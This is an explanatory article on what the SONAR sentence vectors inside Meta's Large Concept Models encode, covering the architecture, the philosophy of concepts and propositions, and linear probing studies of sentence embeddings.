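# What the sentence vectors in Large Concept Models encode

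## How a Large Concept Model works and why its vectors are called concepts

A Large Concept Model (LCM) is a language model that writes text one sentence at a time, rather than one word fragment at a time as ordinary language models do. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta introduced the design in *Large Concept Models* (2024). A separate program called SONAR turns each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the LCM predicts the list for the next sentence from the lists for the earlier sentences. Meta calls each list a concept, on the view that it captures the idea a sentence expresses but not the wording or the language. If that view is right, a person might be able to check an LCM by reading, one idea at a time, what it passes from step to step. The name is less accurate if the numbers also record how long the sentence was or which words it used.

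### Tokens, vectors, encoders and decoders

Almost every language model in use starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000 entries. Because neural networks operate on numbers, the model converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It uses the vectors of all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. After "The bridge closed on", the token "Monday" might get 6% and "purple" almost 0%. The model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process, which is called next-token prediction. Training uses existing text, where the next token is already known, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers it computes with, billions of them in a large model) to give that token a higher probability.

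A vector can also stand for a whole sentence. An encoder is a network that turns text into a vector, and a decoder is one that turns a vector back into text. In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built a matched encoder and decoder for 200 languages and trained them mainly on translation. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) describes how the encoder passes text through 24 layers, then averages the resulting token vectors into one vector of 1,024 numbers. The vector is this size however long the sentence is, and it is all the decoder receives from the original sentence.

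Duquenne and colleagues give an example of one such round trip. The encoder received a long English sentence in which a professor, Dr. Ehud Ur, "cautioned" that some research was still in its "early days". The decoder produced nearly the same sentence, including his name, university and diabetes association, but changed the wording so that he "warned" that the research was in its "early stages". They also point out that a decoder can fill in part of its output from learned patterns of how sentences usually run, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the vector held every detail.

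### One short text, step by step

Suppose an LCM has to continue this text: "The bridge closed on Monday. Inspectors had found a crack in one of the cables."

A segmentation program first cuts the text into sentences. It also splits anything longer than 200 characters, because SONAR handles long sentences poorly. Here it produces two segments, which the SONAR encoder turns into two vectors, x₁ and x₂. This reduces the sequence from about seventeen tokens to two vectors. The shorter sequence is the main practical advantage of the design, because the computation a standard transformer (the type of network inside nearly all language models) requires grows with the square of its input length.

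The predictor is a transformer, and it is the only part that Meta trains when it builds an LCM. The SONAR encoder and decoder stay frozen, meaning their parameters do not change. In its simplest version, the predictor rescales the incoming numbers by subtracting each coordinate's median and dividing by its spread, computes a new vector x̂₃ from x₁ and x₂, and undoes the rescaling. The SONAR decoder then turns x̂₃ into a sentence, say "Repairs will take about six weeks." If the target language were Vietnamese, the decoder would use the same vector, and the predictor would not have to run again.

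To continue, the LCM appends x̂₃ to the sequence and predicts x̂₄ from x₁, x₂ and x̂₃, without using the decoded sentence. The prediction can therefore draw on any information in x̂₃ that is missing from the decoded sentence. SentenceVAE, another sentence-level design from 2024, has to decode each prediction into text and encode that text again before it can continue.

The stopping rule also compares vectors. Barrault and colleagues ended every training document with the sentence "End of text." The LCM stops when the cosine similarity between a predicted vector and that sentence's vector exceeds 0.9. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction.) The model also stops when the similarity between two successive predictions exceeds 0.9, which usually means it has begun to repeat itself.

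### Three ways to predict the next vector

The hard part is choosing x̂₃. A token model can give a probability to every token in its finite vocabulary, but there is no finite list of possible sentences, and many different ones could sensibly follow the crack in the cable. Barrault and colleagues tried three approaches, each with a predictor of about 1.6 billion parameters.

Direct regression is the simplest. The predictor f, with parameters θ, outputs one vector, and training penalises the squared distance between that vector and the real next one, summed over the sentences of a document and averaged over documents:

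$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n}\big\|f(x_{<n};\theta)-x_n\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here x₍<n₎ stands for all the vectors before sentence n. The trouble shows up as soon as there are two plausible continuations. Say that half the time the bridge text goes on to the repairs, with vector a, and half the time to the traffic jams, with vector b. If the predictor outputs v, its expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\|v-a\|^2+\tfrac12\|v-b\|^2=\Big\|v-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\Big\|^2+\tfrac14\|a-b\|^2.$$

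The last term does not depend on v, so the best output is the midpoint of a and b. With more continuations, the best output is the probability-weighted average of their vectors. An average of sentence vectors may not be the vector of any sentence, or may be the vector of one that makes no sense.

Diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, gets around this by sampling. Training mixes the real next vector x with random noise ε to give αₜx + σₜε, where the step t sets the proportions, and the predictor learns to recover x from the mixture and the preceding sentences. Meta used 100 noise levels in training. To write a new sentence, the LCM starts from pure noise and removes it in 40 steps. The loss is still a squared error, so the first prediction is still close to an average of the possible continuations. But each step leaves the vector a little nearer to one continuation than to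 the others, which shifts the next prediction toward that continuation, until the vector ends up close to it. A different random start can lead to a different sentence. The "one-tower" version uses a single 32-layer network to process the context and remove the noise, while the "two-tower" version processes the context once with a 5-layer network and removes the noise step by step with a 13-layer network.

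Quantization restores a finite set of choices. The team used 15 million English sentences to build 64 codebooks, each a list of 8,192 standard vectors. To code a sentence vector, one takes the nearest entry in the first codebook, then the entry in the second codebook nearest to the remainder, and so on, until the sum of 64 entries approximates the original. The predictor chooses these entries one codebook at a time, from coarse to fine, either by giving each of the 8,192 entries a probability, as a token model does with tokens, or by predicting a vector and choosing an entry near it. Text decoded from all 64 entries reached only around 70% of the BLEU score (a measure of word-sequence overlap with the original) that uncoded SONAR vectors achieve, although retraining the decoder on coded vectors recovered some of the loss.

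The results below from Barrault and colleagues show the averaging problem. The distances come from C4, a collection of web text, and the coherence scores from stories that the models wrote after further training on story data.

| Predictor | Distance to the real next vector | Same, after decoding and re-encoding | Story coherence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.204 | 0.261 | 0.482 |
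| Diffusion, one-tower | 0.279 | 0.273 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, two-tower | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.938 |
| Codes, by predicted vector | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.847 |
| Codes, by probability | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.704 |
| Ordinary token model (1.4B) | – | – | 0.984 |

Regression's predictions are the closest to the real next vector because it is trained to minimize that distance. This advantage disappears when the decoder turns the prediction into a sentence. The averaged vector probably lay away from the vectors of real sentences, as the team also suggests, and the decoder moved it to the nearest plausible one. The stories regression produces are correspondingly bad. Diffusion does far better, though a token model trained on the same data is still slightly ahead.

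Meta then scaled up the two-tower design, which needs less memory, to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or 142.4 billion sentences. A reader commenting on *Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper*, an online summary, calculated that this is about 19 tokens per concept, so the model's maximum context of 2,048 concepts corresponds to about 39,000 tokens. On summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the 7B model scored 36.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 35.0 for Meta's token model Llama 3.1 8B. On summaries of long documents at a tenth of their length, it scored 29.4 against Llama's 42.9. Llama scored higher on an automatic fluency classifier in both cases.

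### What Meta claims for the concept level

Barrault and colleagues define a concept as "an abstract atomic idea", which in practice would often correspond to a sentence. They aim to model reasoning "at a purely semantic level", independent of any particular language. They write that the LCM "neither has information on the input language or modality" (the medium, such as text or speech) nor produces output in a particular language or modality. They also list "better readability of long-form output by a human" among the benefits of an explicit hierarchy, with ideas on one level and words on the level below. Meta (2024) wrote in its public announcement that the goal was to "decouple reasoning from language representation", and compared the model to a presenter who gives the same talk several times, expressing the same ideas from the slides in different words.

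Some of this follows from the architecture and doesn't depend on experimental results. Each segment becomes one vector of fixed size. The predictor receives these vectors instead of tokens, with no label identifying the language or medium they came from.

The claim that a vector holds only an idea is an empirical one about what SONAR's training produced, and the architecture doesn't settle it. The predictor receives no language label, but the encoder might place French sentences in a slightly different region from their English translations, in which case the vector itself would carry the language. It could carry sentence length or word choice in the same way. Barrault and colleagues say fairly openly that equating a sentence with a concept is a working assumption, made to test whether the approach is feasible. They also describe a tension in their choice of vectors, because language modelling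 requires names and numbers to be encoded without loss, while reasoning is supposed to benefit from abstraction. Since a decoder must be able to rebuild the sentence from its vector, the vector may need to contain more than the idea.

Meta's best evidence for language independence is that the 7B model, trained only on English, could summarise news in dozens of other languages. Its average ROUGE-L score was 20.2 across six languages that Llama 3.1 8B officially supports, including English, compared with Llama's 19.7. It scored 30.4 on Vietnamese. These results would be hard to get if translations had unrelated vectors, but they only require the vectors to have enough in common for the predictor to work with. The vectors could still carry plenty of information about the source language.

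The readability claim has less support. The scores for the models' output come from automatic metrics rather than human readers. In the closest test, the model also predicted a one-sentence plan at each paragraph break, which added a level of hierarchy. Llama 3.1 8B rated the coherence of the resulting texts at 2.82 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.74 without the plans. The difference is statistically significant but small, and coherence is only part of what makes a long text easy to read.

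### Later systems

Several groups have since built on the idea, keeping different parts of it. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, still predict a SONAR vector but train the predictor on the tokens that the frozen decoder produces from it. Their largest model wrote better children's stories than their retrained versions of Meta's regression and diffusion LCMs, but worse ones than an ordinary token model. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, present v-SONAR, which maps images and video into SONAR's space, and report that an LCM trained only on English text can caption videos from the resulting vectors. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, trained OmniSONAR, Meta's successor to SONAR, on more than 4,200 language varieties. Their accompanying language model, Spectrum, takes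 in sentence vectors but generates text token by token through Llama 3.2 3B instead of by diffusion in the concept space.

*MIMIR* stays closest to the original. Musacchio, Siciliani and Basile (2026) trained this 1.6-billion-parameter two-tower LCM on 38.9 billion sentences in 46 languages, partly because they had found that SONAR gives English sentences and their translations different vectors. They also note that Meta never released the trained weights of its own LCM. Outsiders can examine the vectors directly because SONAR's encoder and decoder are public. The code for training an LCM is public too, but outsiders have to train their own predictor or use a successor.

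## What separates a concept, a sentence and a proposition

Testing whether a vector holds an idea requires a way to tell where one idea ends and the next begins, and Meta's term for the unit, "concept", does not provide one. In philosophy and psychology, a concept is usually smaller than a sentence, such as DOG or BRIDGE (the capitals distinguish the concept from the word). Meta uses the term for something closer to what a whole sentence expresses, which philosophers call a proposition. The match is loose, because many sentences express several propositions and some express none.

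### Concepts and propositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* entry defines propositions as the sharable objects of attitudes such as belief and doubt, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. If an engineer believes that the bridge closed on Monday and a bus driver doubts it, the engineer believes the same proposition that the driver doubts. That proposition is different from the thought in the engineer's head, which the driver does not share, and from the closing of the bridge, which is an event and so cannot be false. People often introduce propositions as what a sentence and its translation have in common, so the notion suits an encoder that is supposed to ignore which language a sentence is in.

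A sentence is a string of words, and the same string can express different propositions. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith looks out of a window in London and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, also believes that it is raining because of yesterday's weather report, but the sun is out. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they believe different propositions, although both would say "It is raining."

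Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) entry. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy, her belief contains the concepts DAVE, CATHY and TALLER. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The default view in cognitive science treats them as mental representations. Some philosophers instead treat a concept as an ability, so that having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Others treat it as an abstract object, the meaning of a word or phrase. None of these views makes a concept the size of a sentence. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, stresses that concepts recombine. Someone who has the concepts ANJI, LOVES and BRYCE can think that Anji loves Bryce and also that Bryce loves Anji. Many theorists hold that something must recombine in this way to count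 as a concept, a requirement called the "generality constraint".

Meta's phrase "abstract atomic idea" therefore fits DOG better than it fits a sentence. What a sentence says has parts and can be true or false, while DOG on its own is neither true nor false. A token model receives "Anji" and "Bryce" as separate inputs, but an LCM receives the whole sentence as a single vector of 1,024 numbers, with no marked place for who loves whom. If the vector does encode these parts, researchers have to work out how. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) uses "concept" in another sense. Its concept sequence is shorter than the token sequence by a set factor, so the size of a concept depends on a number of tokens and not on sentence boundaries.

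Philosophers disagree about when two sentences express the same proposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several accounts. One treats propositions as ordered structures, so "a loves b" is ⟨loving, a, b⟩ and "b loves a" is ⟨loving, b, a⟩, which has the same parts in a different order. Another identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which it is true. On that account, "the sign is triangular" and "the sign is trilateral" express one proposition, since no shape could be one without the other, yet a person might believe that the sign is triangular without believing that it is trilateral. The philosopher Jeffrey King distinguishes propositions more finely, letting differences in sentence structure carry over into the proposition. On his account, "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John" would presumably express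 different propositions.

A practical middle course for testing an encoder is to treat two sentences as expressing the same proposition if one is an exact translation or paraphrase of the other, and to count an active sentence and its passive version as paraphrases. This choice of standard affects the result, because an encoder that distinguishes active from passive has recorded wording by this standard but may have recorded the proposition by King's.

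### Sentences that do not express exactly one proposition

"The bridge closed on Monday because inspectors had found a crack" conveys that the bridge closed on Monday, that inspectors had found a crack, and that the crack was the reason. A reader could accept that both events happened but reject the explanation. Treating the sentence as a single compound proposition makes all of it false if one part is false, but anyone checking the text will want to know which part. The number of clauses doesn't reliably give the number of propositions asserted, because "If inspectors found a crack, the bridge closed" has two clauses and asserts neither.

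SONAR encodes each sentence without its neighbours, so the vector for a sentence with a pronoun may not determine which proposition the sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry gives the example "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him." Liz may have joined in and poked Stanley, or she may have poked Phil because he tickled Stanley. The encoder receives only "Liz poked him" and computes the same vector either way. The predictor also receives the vector for the first sentence, so it might resolve the pronoun. The answer would then be somewhere inside the predictor, and examining the SONAR vectors one at a time would not reveal it.

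Even the surrounding text may not settle which proposition "I am here now" expresses. David Kaplan distinguished the character of such a sentence, its fixed linguistic meaning, from its content, which is what a speaker says with it on one occasion. The character of "I" picks out whoever is speaking. In *Demonstratives* (1989), Kaplan requires the speaker of a context to be at its place and time, which makes "I am here now" true whenever someone says it. But if Ana says it in Lisbon on Tuesday, the content is that Ana is in Lisbon on Tuesday, which could have been false. A vector computed from these four words can capture at most the character.

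Written text, which LCMs train on, makes this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a postcard on which "now" means the time of writing and a will in which "now" means the time the lawyer reads it. "I am not here now" on an answering machine seems true when the owner is out, although Kaplan's theory makes it false in every context. A translator can handle all of these sentences without knowing who wrote them or when, so training an encoder mainly on translation does little to make it supply those facts, which it usually has no way to do.

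Questions and commands have meanings but no truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this point to the Stoics, who held that only the meanings of declarative sentences are true or false. "Did the bridge close on Monday?" concerns the same proposition as "The bridge closed on Monday" but doesn't assert it, and "Close the bridge" tells someone to make a proposition true. An LCM needs vectors for questions and commands because it receives all text, including a user's instructions, as concept vectors. An auditor who listed only the propositions would leave out whether the text stated them, asked about them or ordered someone to make them true.

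A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "The crack has stopped growing" asserts that the crack is not growing now, and takes for granted that there is a crack and that it used to grow. These presuppositions remain when the sentence is negated ("The crack has not stopped growing") or turned into a question ("Has the crack stopped growing?"). Philosophers disagree about the original sentence's truth value if there is no crack. It is false on Bertrand Russell's analysis of phrases like "the crack", and neither true nor false on P. F. Strawson's. A complete list of what the sentence conveys would therefore have to record which items it asserts and which it assumes.

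Some of the vectors that Meta calls concepts serve as punctuation. For example, the sentence "End of text." marks where an LCM should stop. When Barrault and colleagues train the model to follow instructions, they also end each answer with "End of response." Musacchio and colleagues add "User turn." and "Assistant turn." to conversations to show whose words follow. SONAR encodes these strings like any others, and the predictor reads and produces their vectors in the same sequence as the vectors for news and stories. One could read "End of text." as a proposition about the document, but it is there to control the program, much like a full stop or a line break. The planning experiment at Meta also added a "break concept" for the end of a paragraph.

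### How the splitter sets the unit

In practice, a sentence splitter determines what an LCM treats as one concept, not a theory of propositions. Barrault and colleagues compared two splitters, each with and without a maximum length. SpaCy applies rules, while Segment any Text (SaT) estimates the probability of a sentence boundary at each token and works better when punctuation and capitals are missing. If a sentence is too long, the capped version of SpaCy cuts it at punctuation marks, and the capped version of SaT cuts it at the next most probable boundary.

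The comparison used 10,000 documents, or about 500,000 sentences. The team encoded each segment with SONAR, decoded the vector and compared the result with the original using BLEU, which measures word-sequence overlap. With a cap of 200 characters, SaT scored slightly but consistently higher than SpaCy. Without a cap, both scored much lower, especially on sentences over 250 characters. Meta therefore used SaT with the cap to prepare its training data.

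This is a sensible engineering test, but it measures how well the wording is preserved. A split that cuts a proposition in half scores well if both halves come back intact, and a perfect paraphrase loses points. For example, this sentence has 222 characters: "If the engineers who inspected the northern cables last week are right that the crack has reached the inner strands and is still growing by several millimetres a month, the bridge will have to stay closed until the spring." Cutting it at the comma would leave "the bridge will have to stay closed until the spring" as a separate segment. Both pieces might decode perfectly, but the second would assert outright what the original says only on a condition.

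The cap also differs between systems. Musacchio and colleagues use SaT with a maximum length of 256, so a sentence that Meta's pipeline would split purely because of its length can enter their model as one concept.

Barrault and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that sentences over 120 characters "could reasonably be considered as several concepts", and that finer splitting does not necessarily separate those concepts well. Their cap is 200 characters, so segments of 120 to 200 characters stay whole even though, by their estimate, they may hold more than one concept. Lowering the cap might not help. Short segments are less fragile on average, meaning that noise in the vector changes their decoded text less, but the team warns that a cut in the wrong place can produce pieces that are more fragile than the original.

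*Large Concept Models: Language Modeling in a Sentence Representation Space* also gives a reason to use units smaller than a sentence. Most sentences occur only once, even in a large corpus, so a predictor is rarely trained on the same concept twice. Units that recur across documents would give it more to generalise from, but the paper says it is difficult to build such units so that they also work across languages and media.

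### Three tests

We can test whether a vector represents a proposition by checking for three properties. Invariance means that sentences expressing the same proposition get nearly the same vector. Sensitivity means that sentences expressing different propositions get distinguishable vectors. Separability means that each proposition in a compound sentence can be read from the vector individually, without first reconstructing the whole sentence. The examples below avoid pronouns and words like "here" so that missing context can't explain an encoder's failure.

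| Sentence to set beside "Ana warned Ben." | What the vectors should show |
|---|---|
| "Ben was warned by Ana." | Nearly the same vector (invariance) |
| "Ana a averti Ben." (French) | Nearly the same vector (invariance) |
| "Ben warned Ana." | A distinguishable vector (sensitivity) |
| "Ana did not warn Ben." | A distinguishable vector (sensitivity) |
| "Ana warned Ben and the bridge closed." | The warning is readable whatever happened to the bridge (separability) |
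| "If Ana warned Ben, the bridge closed." | The warning is readable as a condition, not as a fact (separability) |

Neither invariance nor sensitivity means much alone. An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would be perfectly invariant, and one that gave every distinct string a random vector would be perfectly sensitive. A useful comparison puts them together. If E(s) is the vector for sentence s, and cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors, one would like to find

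$$\cos\big(E(\text{Ana warned Ben}),\,E(\text{Ben was warned by Ana})\big) > \cos\big(E(\text{Ana warned Ben}),\,E(\text{Ben warned Ana})\big).$$

The passive sentence keeps the proposition but adds two words and reverses the order of the names, while the swapped sentence keeps all three words but changes who warned whom. An encoder that mostly records which words occur will therefore place the swapped sentence closer to the original than the passive. An encoder can be sensitive to the swap without satisfying the inequality, since a trained classifier might reliably detect a small difference between the swapped sentences. But the predictor learns by reducing squared distance, so confusing two nearby vectors adds little to its error, even if one sentence reverses the meaning of the other. How SONAR handles such pairs has to be tested separately.

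Separability is a stricter requirement. Suppose P is "Ana warned Ben" and Q is "the bridge closed", and we encode the four sentences that join P or its denial to Q or its denial. A method for reading P from the vectors should return yes for both sentences that assert P and no for both that deny it. It should also work when Q is replaced with a new claim, such as one about football. Otherwise, the method may only have memorised whole sentences.

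An encoder could pass the other two tests and still fail this one. For example, it could assign a random vector to each compound proposition and use that vector for every paraphrase and translation. Invariance and sensitivity would both hold for whole sentences, but the vectors for "P and Q" and "P and not Q" would have nothing in common that a reader could recognise as P. This test matters most for auditing a model proposition by proposition.

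The design of LCMs also limits these tests, whatever SONAR's quality. Any encoder that receives only "She warned him" will give it the same vector whether the surrounding text is about Ana and Ben or two other people. The invariance and sensitivity tests compare vectors of known sentences, so they apply most directly to the encoder. The predictor's vectors have no original sentences to compare them with.

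### Vectors for single propositions

Separability would be easier to achieve if each proposition had its own vector, and some researchers outside the LCM line have worked towards that. In *PropSegmEnt* (2022), Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues observe that one sentence can contain propositions with different truth values. Expert annotators marked more than 45,000 propositions within sentences and judged whether another document on the same topic supported each one. Programs can be trained on this data to find propositions and check them separately.

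*Sub-Sentence Encoder* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an encoder that reads a whole text and produces a separate vector for each proposition in it. Each vector draws on the words that belong to its proposition and, because the encoder processes those words in context, can also draw on the rest of the text. Training pulls together the vectors of propositions that mean the same in different texts and pushes others apart. For "Ana warned Ben and the bridge closed", the encoder would give one vector for the warning and another for the closure. The words that make up each proposition still have to be identified, so the method needs a way to segment sentences into propositions.

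An LCM could not simply replace SONAR with the sub-sentence encoder, because that encoder has no decoder to turn its vectors back into text. Barrault and colleagues say their method could work with any space of fixed-size sentence vectors that has both an encoder and a decoder. They name better splitting, and mapping one sentence to several vectors, as a major direction for future research. The model that Musacchio and colleagues released in 2026 still uses one vector per segment.

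## What it means to say that a vector encodes something

To say that a sentence vector encodes a property, such as the tense of the main verb, can mean any of four things:

- **Recoverable:** some method can work the property out from the vector, however complicated that method is.
- **Linearly readable:** a weighted sum of the vector's numbers is enough to tell.
- **Dominant in distances:** the property largely determines which vectors lie close together.
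- **Used:** the decoder or the predictor would produce different output if the vector lacked the property.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. Comparing cosines, as with "Ana warned Ben" and its variants, shows which differences between sentences most affect the distance between their vectors. Someone auditing an LCM also needs to know which information in the vectors the predictor uses. Much of the research measures linear readability, which is easy to test.

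### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from vectors, without changing the encoder. Suppose the question is whether the main verb is in the past or the present tense. The researcher collects sentences, labels each one past or present, and runs them through the encoder. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, the probe has 1,024 weights, w, and a constant, b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

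$$p(\text{past}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels higher probabilities. If there are more than two possible labels, the probe computes one weighted sum for each and turns the sums into probabilities. The researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences and compares it with the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

A probe can be very accurate even if it uses only a small part of a vector, as an invented example shows. Suppose the vectors have 1,024 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1 within a language. Half the sentences are English, with an average of +3 on the first coordinate, and half are French, with an average of −3. The other 1,023 coordinates average 0 in both languages. The best probe checks only the sign of the first coordinate. It is wrong only when that coordinate is more than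 three standard deviations from its language's average, in the direction of the other language. This happens 0.13% of the time, so the probe is right 99.87% of the time.

The difference between the languages adds 3² = 9 to the total variance, so its share is

$$\frac{9}{1024+9}=\frac{9}{1033}\approx 0.87\%.$$

Two random sentences in the same language are about 45.3 apart, and two in different languages about 45.7. Language can be read almost perfectly from the vectors here, yet it hardly affects the distances between unrelated sentences. But if a French sentence and its English translation differed only on the language coordinate, language would account for the whole distance between them, which would be 6.

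### Where the four claims come apart

Saying that a property can be recovered from a vector is a weak claim, because if a decoder can rebuild the sentence exactly, anyone can recover every property of its wording by decoding the vector and reading the result. A linear probe may still miss some of those properties. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1, and the sentence is in the past tense when their signs match and in the present tense when they differ. Multiplying the coordinates always gives the tense, but no weighted sum of them can separate past from present.

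One version of SONAR shows that the content a decoder can recover from vectors need not dominate the distances between them. Duquenne and colleagues first trained an encoder and decoder on translation alone. The decoder's reconstructions of the input scored 28.6 on a BLEU-type measure of overlap. They also searched for each sentence's translation by vector similarity, with near-copies of altered meaning as decoys, and the error rate was 19.6%. When they added a training objective that rewarded exact reconstruction, the overlap score rose to 94.6 and the search error rate to 65.7%. The meaning was still recoverable, since the decoder could restore the text almost word for word, but the closest vector was usually not the translation's.

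A property can also dominate the distances between vectors without affecting the next network's output. If we multiplied one coordinate by 1,000, it would determine almost every distance, but the output would not depend on it if the network gave it a weight of zero. The LCM predictor has a milder effect. It first divides each coordinate by its spread, so a coordinate that dominates distances between raw SONAR vectors loses most of that dominance before it reaches the predictor's network.

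### Probing sentence vectors

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether probes could predict from a sentence's vector how long the sentence is, whether a given word occurs in it, and which of two given words comes first. They used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and probes with one hidden layer, which can combine coordinates in ways that a linear probe cannot. For the two tasks about words, the probes also received vectors for those words.

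One set of sentence vectors came from an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its own input. Probes on these vectors identified the range a sentence's length fell in with 82% to 87% accuracy at all but the smallest vector sizes, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range. On vectors with 1,000 dimensions, probes got the order of two words right 91% of the time.

The other set averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence. An average is the same whatever order the words come in, yet the probe still got the order right 70% of the time, against 50% for chance. When Adi and colleagues withheld the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, its accuracy fell by about 3 points. Most of its accuracy above chance therefore came from the tendency of some English words to come before others. When the team shuffled the words of each sentence, accuracy on the averages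 fell to chance, while accuracy on the autoencoder's vectors fell only slightly.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, extended this to ten tasks. (Loïc Barrault, a co-author, later worked on the LCM paper.) Each task had 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences, all from books and 5 to 28 words long. The probe received only the sentence vector. The accuracies below, in percent, include results for three versions of a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. One version has random weights, one was trained to reproduce its input, and one was trained to translate English into French.

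| What the probe must tell | Most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Autoencoder | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 99.1 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 17.5 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 51.7 |
| Pattern of the main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 81.9 |
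| Are two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 89.5 |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 90.3 |
| Is the object singular or plural? | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 89.1 |
| Is one noun or verb a substitute? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Are the two clauses swapped? | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 75.4 |

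The team designed the tasks to rule out shortcuts. In the tense task, for example, no main verb in the test sentences was a main verb in the training sentences, so the probe could not memorise them. In the tree-depth task, they chose sentences so that depth did not simply follow length. Some correlations remained. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could score well by detecting that most of the verbs are in the past. It would misclassify "Inspectors say the crack grew and a cable snapped", where the main verb, "say", is in the present.

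The untrained encoder does as well as the trained ones at detecting a substituted word. Its input word vectors already contain a lot of information, and its random weights preserve much of it. A high score therefore doesn't show that the encoder learned to encode the property during training.

The autoencoder's 17.5% on word content is surprisingly low for a network trained to reproduce those words. Conneau and colleagues suggest that its vectors store the words in a complex form that the probe can't easily read. For this task they report a linear probe, because it did better than one with a hidden layer. The words seem to be recoverable from the vectors but not linearly readable, although they give no score for how well the autoencoder reproduced its sentences. For the translation encoder, a hidden layer improved accuracy by more than 3 points on only three tasks: tree depth, substituted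 words and swapped clauses.

Nobody appears to have published results for SONAR on these ten tasks or a comparable set. The translation encoder is the model in the table most similar to SONAR, but it has two layers where SONAR has 24, and it was trained on a single language pair. Its scores can suggest what to look for in SONAR, but they can't replace measurements of SONAR itself.

Existing evidence for SONAR is piecemeal. Kesiraju, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *FLiP*, trained a linear probe with a 100,000-word vocabulary to predict the words of a sentence from its SONAR vector. For a sentence with ten words from the vocabulary, they counted how many of the probe's ten highest-scoring words were right. On English text, an ordinary linear probe got 59%, and a version with its weight matrix split into two factors got 77%. At full size the two can represent the same linear functions, so the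 gap comes entirely from differences in training. A low probe score may therefore mean only that training didn't find the right weights. The 77% may also overstate what the vector contributes, because the constant b raises the scores of common words such as "was" regardless of the vector. A probe with only the constant would show how much of the score this explains.

Among the other partial results, *SPARTA* (2025) reports a SONAR coordinate whose value falls almost linearly as sentences get longer. In *SONAR SAEs*, Pochinkov and Darmawan trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each SONAR vector using about 64 of 131,072 learned directions. This method can find properties that nobody thought to probe for, but someone still has to work out what each direction means. Janeiro and colleagues trained linear classifiers on SONAR and OmniSONAR vectors for practical classification benchmarks,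 not for linguistic properties.

The closest evidence on whether sentence vectors encode who did what to whom comes from other recent encoders. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object from the sentence vectors of ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. All the probes were nearly perfect except the object probe on ModernBERT. The sentences used only 77 possible subjects and objects and five verbs, which makes the task much easier than it would be with ordinary text.

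### When a probe's accuracy misleads

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector reflecting its context. The real task was to label each word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set, and "bridge" kept its label wherever it appeared. No linguistic knowledge helps with such labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. They define

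$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could have got much of its score by memorising words, even though its accuracy on the real task was almost the same as the linear probe's. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

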